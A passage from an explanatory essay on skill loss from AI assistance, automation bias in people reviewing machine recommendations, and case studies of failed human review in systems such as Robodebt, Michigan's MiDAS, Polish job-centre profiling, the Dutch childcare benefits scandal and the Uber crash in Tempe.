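Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess ideas found only in a machine. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its neural network's activity that corresponded to particular ways of playing. They kept the ways of playing that were unusual in human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They reasoned that if another AI could learn an idea, a person might be able to learn it too.

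In an experiment that followed, four top grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new positions illustrating the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They must have learned something more general than a list of moves, though with only four players, luck or practice could explain part of the gain.

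The grandmasters had an advantage over the pupils and programmers because they already knew a great deal about chess and could work out for themselves why AlphaZero's move was good. A beginner has much less knowledge to connect the move to. The result shows that people can learn from an opaque system, but not that most people would.

Chatbots can also teach beginners if someone sets them up to do so. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to do algebra or statistics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but the difference between the ChatGPT and tutor groups could have been due to chance. In the Turkish study, by contrast, the hints only prevented harm.

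The evidence from other tutoring projects is weaker. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* describes chatbots that the University of Houston's pharmacy college restricted to material its teachers had checked. Grades were higher in the years with the chatbots than before, but the students in those years may simply have been better. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it was not allowed to give answers and had to ask about strategy instead.

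Students don't seem to learn more just because they use a more capable model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the stronger ChatGPT-4.

### Exchanging one skill for another

Shen and Tamkin use accounting software as an example of how automation can move people on to other work. Once software did the arithmetic, accountants could spend their time on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Most accountants are probably worse at long addition than their predecessors were, but this matters to few of their clients.

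The exchange was a good one because planning a company's taxes doesn't require being quick at long addition. Programmers, however, may be losing a skill they still need. If AI writes the code and people check it, those people need to be good at finding out why code fails, and this is where the programmers who used AI had fallen furthest behind. People used to learn this skill by writing code themselves. Similarly, a benefits officer who checks a fraud model needs skills that officers used to learn by looking for fraud themselves.

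People who gain an ability by using AI may also lose it as soon as they stop using it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they no longer had it. The consultants hadn't lost any skill they had before using AI, but their employer would have been wrong to think they had become data scientists.

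Skill at working with a particular machine can also become outdated, as may have happened to correspondence chess players when their engines improved.

Bainbridge thought that automation had left many operators with a worse job. Watching an automated plant is very boring but very responsible, and it gives operators no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities the responsibility calls for. At one plant she knew of, the operators would turn off the automation at night and run things by hand unless a manager was there. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, including the confidence it gives them that they could take over if they had to.

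The experiments on pupils, programmers and fraction problems tested only the skill that AI might have displaced, so they can't show how often people lose one skill but gain another that makes up for it. Someone who did badly on the Trio quiz might have become better at asking an AI for code, which the quiz didn't measure.

### What separates good results from bad

It would be useful to know how people should use AI if they want to learn. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it:

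| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
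| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the AI for explanations did about as well as those without AI, or better, while those who let it do the work did much worse. Only people who handed over everything from the start saved much time.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Among the people with AI, the 61 percent who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI, who solved 77 percent.

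The people who asked for explanations chose to use the AI that way and may have been more interested or more able to begin with, so others who ask for explanations may not do as well. Results from Liu and colleagues show how much such differences can matter. Thirty-seven people in the AI group said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the people who had no AI. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined. The short test beforehand had found no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

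None of these studies compared people who tried a problem before getting help with people who didn't. Many teachers sensibly advise trying first, and the grandmasters did so before they saw AlphaZero's moves, but the table gives this advice little support. The group of two programmers with the highest average had the AI write the code before they tried to understand it, while the group of four with the lowest kept bringing their own code back for the AI to fix. These groups are too small to prove anything, but they suggest that what people do after they get an answer may matter as much as whether they tried first.

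The firmest finding concerns the AI's design rather than its users' habits. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints, and only the first group did worse on the test. Because the assignment was random, the pupils' own motivation can't explain the difference. An employer or a school can therefore choose a better design without persuading everyone to study in the right way.

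For experts, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. A benefits office could do much the same by giving each officer some claims to decide without seeing the model's output. DWP's employees, who don't see the model's score, already have to decide for themselves.

Practice costs money, and people still need it as the machine improves. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. A department that bought a fraud model to employ fewer investigators would have to pay the remaining ones to do work the model could have done.

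## Whether people notice the machine's mistakes

An officer who still has the skill to spot a mistake must also look for it while the machine's answer is on her screen. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of failure. In an *omission* error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a *commission* error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

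A benefits officer makes an omission error if the algorithm passes a claim with a forged tenancy agreement and she pays it without opening the document. She makes a commission error if the algorithm flags a hostel resident's claim and she refuses it, although his file contains a letter from the hostel supporting his claim. If her office sends her only flagged claims, she cannot catch omission errors, however alert she is, because she never sees the claims the algorithm wrongly passes.

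### The simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on these errors put students in a crude flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer to monitor the aircraft's systems and recommend actions with students who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all.

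Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed 12 times, six times by announcing nothing and six times by giving a wrong instruction.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, though the map or the gauges would have shown them that each instruction was wrong.

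Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) told the industry that the disparity should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid was right 88 times and helped them a good deal when it was. Removing it would have prevented some mistakes on the events it got wrong but caused more on the other 88.

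The students did little better than the aid would have done alone, though. If its instructions had taken effect automatically, 88 of the 100 events would have gone right. The students corrected 5.64 of its 12 failures but mishandled 4.97 of the 88 events it got right, so their monitoring raised the number of correct outcomes by less than one in 100.

The students obeyed the aid even though they thought it missed some events. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Their estimate may still have been high enough to discourage them from questioning the aid. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people are less likely to question a system once they believe it is right at least 70 percent of the time. The students who said the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more errors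 of both kinds.

### Looking and not looking

A student who obeyed a wrong instruction might have seen the gauge and trusted the computer more, or might never have looked at the gauge. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were pilots who had just heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to decide which engine to turn off.

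Each student answered 18 versions of the question, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They usually followed whichever was more reliable, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges before acting. The students answering the question had an easier job, because they had nothing else to do and the researchers gave them both readings.

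Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also explain automation bias largely in terms of attention. They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people's other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

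On this account, an officer with a ringing phone and a queue of claims acts fairly sensibly when she attends to them instead of to a model that is nearly always right. She makes omission errors because she is looking elsewhere, and commission errors because she doesn't look at the evidence against the recommendation or looks at it without taking it in. Each time she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to skip the next one.

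People can also be wrong about what they looked at. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment in which airline pilots tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that had not been there. A manager who asks an officer whether she read the hostel's letter may therefore get an honest but false answer. Pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance.

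Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. Some worked in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors of either kind. The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a colleague in most offices would have other work. Adding people can make monitoring worse. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

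Training helped a little. Students who received ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong recommendations. Telling students that they *must* verify every recommendation made no significant difference, but explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the average to 2.59. Students given this explanation still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Training may work better against commission errors because receiving a recommendation can remind people to check.

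### One error in 200 cases

The aid in the simulator failed 12 times in about an hour. Many systems fail far less often, which makes their mistakes harder to catch.

Suppose the officer reviews 40 claims a day, and the algorithm gets one in 200 wrong. She will see about one error per working week. If a proper check takes five minutes, she has to spend nearly 17 hours checking claims for every error she might find. An officer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5 percent of the time and will finish much earlier.

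Now suppose she checks conscientiously and skillfully, suspecting 90 percent of the wrong decisions and only 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 200 claims, she will suspect about ten correct decisions and at most one wrong one, so roughly 11 out of 12 of her suspicions will be mistaken. She will probably learn to ignore them. Overturning every decision she suspects without investigating would be worse, because accuracy would fall from 99.5 to about 95 percent.

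She may also never hear about the mistakes she misses. If a claimant she wrongly refused doesn't appeal, it will look to her as if the algorithm was right again.

One remedy is to plant errors. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of harmless bags. If the benefits office added nine false decisions to every 200 real ones, the officer would meet an error in about one claim in 21 and would have a reason to keep looking. The office could also estimate what share of real errors she catches, which is hard to learn otherwise. If she caught six of the nine planted errors, she would probably catch about two thirds of the real ones, as long as the planted ones were equally hard to spot.

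This last condition is hard to meet. Test designers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and the algorithm may make others. Officers may also learn to recognise the tests, for example if every planted error involves a wrong address. The office also has to pay for the extra reviews and make sure that no planted refusal reaches a claimant.

Another remedy is to switch the machine off from time to time, as Bainbridge suggested for keeping up operators' skills. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes it as well established that returning control to the operator intermittently can prevent complacency. But people lose the machine's help while it is off. In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid handled about 94 percent of the ordinary events correctly, and those without it about 82 percent.

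### Radiologists with wrong ratings

Anyone who looks at a gauge can see whether it is in the red zone, and so can tell when an instruction is wrong. Medical images are harder to check, because a doctor can look at one and still be unsure what it shows.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

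| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly less than half the time when the AI's suggested rating was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

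These figures don't show how often a real system misleads radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Three in ten suggestions were wrong. Radiologists with a better system would see far fewer wrong suggestions, but they might be less prepared for them.

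*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, does compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once each way. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only seven of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to offer some protection, but the two studies found different amounts, and the aneurysm study is too small to show that experts are safe.

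The radiologists' mistakes can't all have come from failing to look, because looking at the image was the task. Another likely cause is *anchoring*, in which a first answer pulls later judgements towards it. Someone who has just read that a mammogram is suspicious may find a faint shadow more worrying than she otherwise would. Likewise, the officer who sees a fraud flag first may read a recent change of address as an attempt to hide, when she would otherwise have assumed the claimant had moved house.

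An AI should sometimes prompt a doctor to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor can become more confident because an AI agrees with her without learning anything more about the image.

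The obvious remedy for anchoring is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting an answer, such as making them wait for it or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong answers with these designs than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. But they liked the designs less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

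People who decide before seeing the machine's answer can also become anchored to their own answer instead. The radiologists who read knee scans mostly kept their first answer when the AI disagreed, so they avoided many of its mistakes but also missed many of its corrections. If a machine is much more accurate than the person reviewing it, the missed corrections may well matter more.

### Doctors with a chatbot

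A language model can state a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found tested the idea.

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial to measure how much faulty advice from GPT-4o harms doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had been trained in AI, and they could consult the model or ignore it. According to Patel, a doctor who writes a newsletter on healthcare technology, the doctors diagnosed six cases, and half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose advice contained no errors.

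If all the harm came in the three cases with errors, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on those cases. That is a much smaller drop than the radiologists', perhaps because a written case gives a doctor more to reason about, or because the doctors knew more about AI. But training and freedom to ignore the model didn't fully protect them. The trial doesn't show whether they would have done better with no advice, since the comparison group had good advice.

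Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly increased accuracy, while incorrect advice reduced it below what people achieved without help.

The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This may be why, as the review concludes, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong answers. An explanation helps an officer catch a mistake if it points to something she can check. If it says "This bank account appears on three other claims", she can look up those claims in a minute and may find the hostel. An explanation such as "The pattern of activity is consistent with organised fraud" sounds like a reason but gives her nothing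 to check.

Showing people only the AI's evidence, as in the fact-checking study, keeps them from copying its conclusion, but they have to spend time reading the evidence.

Confidence scores are another popular remedy. Qazi's team designed a second trial to test them, with 72 doctors and advice from ChatGPT-5.1. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a two-part "nudge" in which doctors learn how accurate the model usually is, then see a coloured signal for how far to trust it in each case.

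The first part addresses general overconfidence in the model, but it doesn't show a doctor which answers are wrong. Skitka's students already knew that the aid made mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result with chest X-rays, where clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

The coloured signal could help more, because it points doctors to particular cases. It saves them effort if most of the wrong answers carry a warning, but a green signal beside a wrong answer gives them another reason to accept it. The model that flagged the flooded families would have shown green for all sixty. So an office should test a confidence score against the machine's actual errors before asking staff to rely on it, and test it again when circumstances change.

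Time pressure makes all of this worse. In the trial's protocol, Qazi and colleagues say that fatigue, incentives to work quickly and shared responsibility also lead people to accept a machine's answer. Disagreeing with the model takes a doctor longer, because she has to work out why they differ before she can move on to the next patient. If her employer measures how many patients she sees per hour, she has an incentive to agree. Telling her to think carefully will have little effect unless she also has time to do it.

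### People who don't simply defer

So far, the evidence makes automation bias look like a general weakness. But some researchers have looked for it and not found it.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. When other information contradicted the advice people were given, they were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence".

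The civil servants in the third experiment were no more likely to follow the advice when it matched a stereotype. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to the problem. That is possible, though the experiment can't show whether they would have behaved differently before the scandal or how long any effect will last.

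Selective adherence is a particular problem for human oversight because it can turn an algorithm's random mistakes into discriminatory ones. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags ten foreign-born claimants and ten others. An officer who is more inclined to believe the flags on foreign-born claimants might clear two of those claimants and eight of the others. She would correct half the algorithm's mistakes, but eight of the ten that remain would affect foreign-born claimants.

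*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers would correct a discriminatory AI. Professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair AI led to less biased choices, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

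The overseers would have struggled to do much better by looking at one case at a time. If a model rejects a woman with average qualifications, the decision may look reasonable. The discrimination appears only when someone compares the decision with what the model did for similar men, so an overseer needs those comparisons to notice it, however carefully she reads each application.

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Radiology societies describe it as the opposite of automation bias in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), found that people forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing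 to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

Something similar may happen in medicine, although doctors can also neglect good advice for other reasons. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The doctors must have failed to use at least some of its correct answers.

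How much people know about AI may also affect how far they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave members of the public in nine countries an identification task set in a security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might likewise make a suspicious officer too trusting, but the experiment didn't test this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

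### How both can be true

Dietvorst's participants lost faith in a machine after they saw it make mistakes. Skitka's students were too busy to notice many of their machine's mistakes, and people can't lose faith over errors they haven't noticed. An officer might therefore trust a fraud model too much for months, hear about one terrible refusal on the news, and then start overriding the model's sound decisions.

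The same person can over-rely and under-rely on a machine in a single day. Suppose a machine is right about 90 of 100 claims, and an officer rejects ten of its decisions, as many as it got wrong. If she can't tell good decisions from bad ones, she will on average reject nine that were right, which is under-reliance, and one that was wrong. She will accept the other nine wrong decisions, which is over-reliance. Her manager can't detect either problem from her 90 percent rate of agreement with the machine.

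A test of a remedy should count the correct answers people reject as well as the errors they catch, because making people more suspicious of everything is an easy way to reduce wrong acceptances. The officer in the earlier example reviewed 1,000 claims, corrected 30 of the machine's errors and changed 45 of its correct answers to wrong ones, which left 885 claims right. Suppose a stern warning about automation bias leads her to correct 50 errors but change 90 correct answers to wrong ones. The office would now get 860 claims right, but a trainer who tested her only on the machine's errors would report a great improvement.

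## Human review in deployed systems: failures and successes

In the experiments on automation bias, every participant could disagree with the machine. In practice, some organisations have removed that chance by taking people out of the process. Others have kept reviewers but allowed them only a few minutes per case, not told them why the system selected it, or left them with nothing to do for hours except watch.

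A scandal in automated government can be evidence that human review fails only if someone reviewed the system's decisions. If nobody did, the case leaves open whether a reviewer would have helped. Critics often list both kinds of scandal together as failures of human oversight.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission that later examined it, the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

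Murray, Cheong and Paterson explain in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) that a simple algorithm compared people's fortnightly benefit payments with their annual income from tax records. To make the two comparable, it spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her $26,000 in earnings averages $1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the algorithm counts $1,000 of income in each of those fortnights, calculates that she was overpaid, and sends her a debt notice.

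Compliance officers had the job of investigating such discrepancies and contacting the people concerned. In the scheme's online phase, the system calculated debts and sent the notices itself. Murray and colleagues quote the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". To challenge a debt, claimants had to check the system's work themselves, and they needed payslips from the period in question, which could be years earlier.

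In 2019 the Federal Court declared that debt notices issued under the scheme were not valid. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA (2024). The scheme was supposed to save money, but Murray and colleagues put its cost at A$565 million.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." This is right if the human could have asked a casual worker for her payslips and used her real income for each fortnight. But an officer told to approve debts based on averaged income would have slowed the process and still approved the same unlawful debts.

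The mistake was in the rule, and it affected anyone whose income was uneven. Correcting individual cases would have been a poor substitute for abandoning the rule, but an ordinary compliance officer had no power to abandon it. Recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would give staff a say in the rules themselves. The welfare agency would consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and managers would have a process for reviewing and responding to their feedback.

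### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013, when it was short of money. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to STPP (2024), a public policy programme at the University of Michigan.

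Michigan's MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that it made these decisions for nearly two years without active human oversight. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong.

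That figure doesn't necessarily apply to the cases the state hadn't reviewed. But the state's Auditor General found a similar pattern in appeals, where only 8 percent of the fraud findings were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so this figure alone would prove little about the rest. The Auditor General also found that many of the accused had never received a notice, and people can't appeal an accusation they don't know about.

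Part of the trouble was a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often issued accusations based on incomplete records. A clerk who checked its findings against the same records might have agreed with many of them. To do better, she would have had to phone the claimant or the former employer.

In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings, as FOX 17 reports in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Some waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

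In both Robodebt's online phase and the first two years of MiDAS, the organisation had decided that it could do without human review, so neither case is evidence that people are bad at reviewing automated decisions.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most of the regular programmes. The software was meant to advise clerks, who could change the profile it assigned.

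*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that about half of the clerks had changed a profile at least once, but that clerks changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles.

Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the low rate doesn't prove that the clerks missed many mistakes. But their working conditions would have discouraged them from disagreeing even with a bad result. Each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the clerk had to get the other 16 in an interview. In 2015, 69 percent of the interviews took at most four minutes, or 15 seconds per question.

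Clerks could accept the profile and move on to the next person, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the screen showed a green warning that the system recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They were unlikely to be questioned for accepting the computer's proposal.

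The clerks still influenced the results in ways the override rate doesn't measure. They asked the questions, interpreted the replies and chose from a list of standard answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. The 22 listed obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness. One clerk said she would tick "too much competition" for a homeless man if she thought his only problem was lacking an address. She also described making sure that some people ended up in the third profile, whatever their automatic score.

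A clerk could therefore get the profile she wanted by changing the answers. Because she hadn't overridden the software, she left no justification for anyone to check. The unemployed person couldn't correct the answers because he didn't know what they were, and he had no right of appeal. The ministry had introduced the tool partly to reduce arbitrary decisions by clerks, but the tool made some of those decisions harder to see.

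In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others clerks treated its answer as one part of a broader assessment. The software was the same everywhere, so the difference must have come from how offices used it. Most earlier research had attributed over-reliance to the limits of human thinking, but *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology all affected how well frontline staff could oversee the algorithm.

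The state's audit office concluded that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and 44 percent of local job centres said it was useless in their daily work. But it ended because of a narrower legal objection. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

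### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims knew less than the Polish clerks, who at least knew which answers had gone into a profile. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

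An official in this position knows only that the computer flagged the file as suspicious, so she looks for something wrong. In a year of childcare paperwork, she may well find a missing signature or a small payment without a receipt. At the time, the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the costs had to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

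Under that rule, a careful reviewer could do more harm than a careless one, because she would find more missing receipts. Giving her better information about the score would not have helped the parents much unless she could also decide that a missing receipt didn't justify ruining a family.

The model had used nationality as one of its risk factors, and the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But many parents came under investigation because human fraud teams had targeted their childcare agency. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Judges had reviewed the harsh repayments for years and upheld them. The government resigned in January 2021.

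The judges had time, legal training and the power to overturn a decision, a combination almost no frontline reviewer has. They failed because they accepted the same wrong interpretation of the law as the officials whose decisions they were reviewing, so their independence in other ways did not help them catch the mistake.

### The test car in Tempe

A person overseeing an automated system may have the authority to intervene but not be watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driver, who was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong, was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact.

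The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

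The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly, and failing to deal with the complacency that comes from watching an automated car. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded video of its drivers but seldom checked the footage.

This was the kind of job Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. Complacency was predictable, even if this driver's behaviour was unusually bad. Uber could have kept the second person or used the cameras to warn drivers who looked away.

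Only the driver faced criminal charges. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the driver's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with only limited control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that built it. She developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which much of the criticism fell on the control room operators.

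The Tempe driver is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had more control than most people in that position. Her job was to watch the road, and if she had, she could probably have braked in time or at least slowed down. But her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility for having her work alone at night in a job that required constant attention, and for not checking whether she was watching the road.

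A Polish clerk or a benefits officer could also end up in a crumple zone, because if a wrong decision becomes a scandal, the organisation can point out that a member of staff approved it. Green (2022), writing about government algorithms, warns that human oversight can let agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes institutional oversight instead, which would control whether and how an organisation uses an algorithm. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show evidence that its reviewers could do what it expected of them.

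The Polish ministry could have run such a test cheaply by planting wrong profiles in a few offices and counting how many the clerks changed.

### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ran something like this test by accident. Its child welfare hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of bad outcomes, such as a child's removal from home. The highest-risk cases carried the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who didn't want to investigate one needed a supervisor's approval.

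The county later discovered that the system had been calculating some of the inputs wrongly, often entering zero where the records contained something else. Many workers had therefore seen scores that were too low or too high, though usually not by much.

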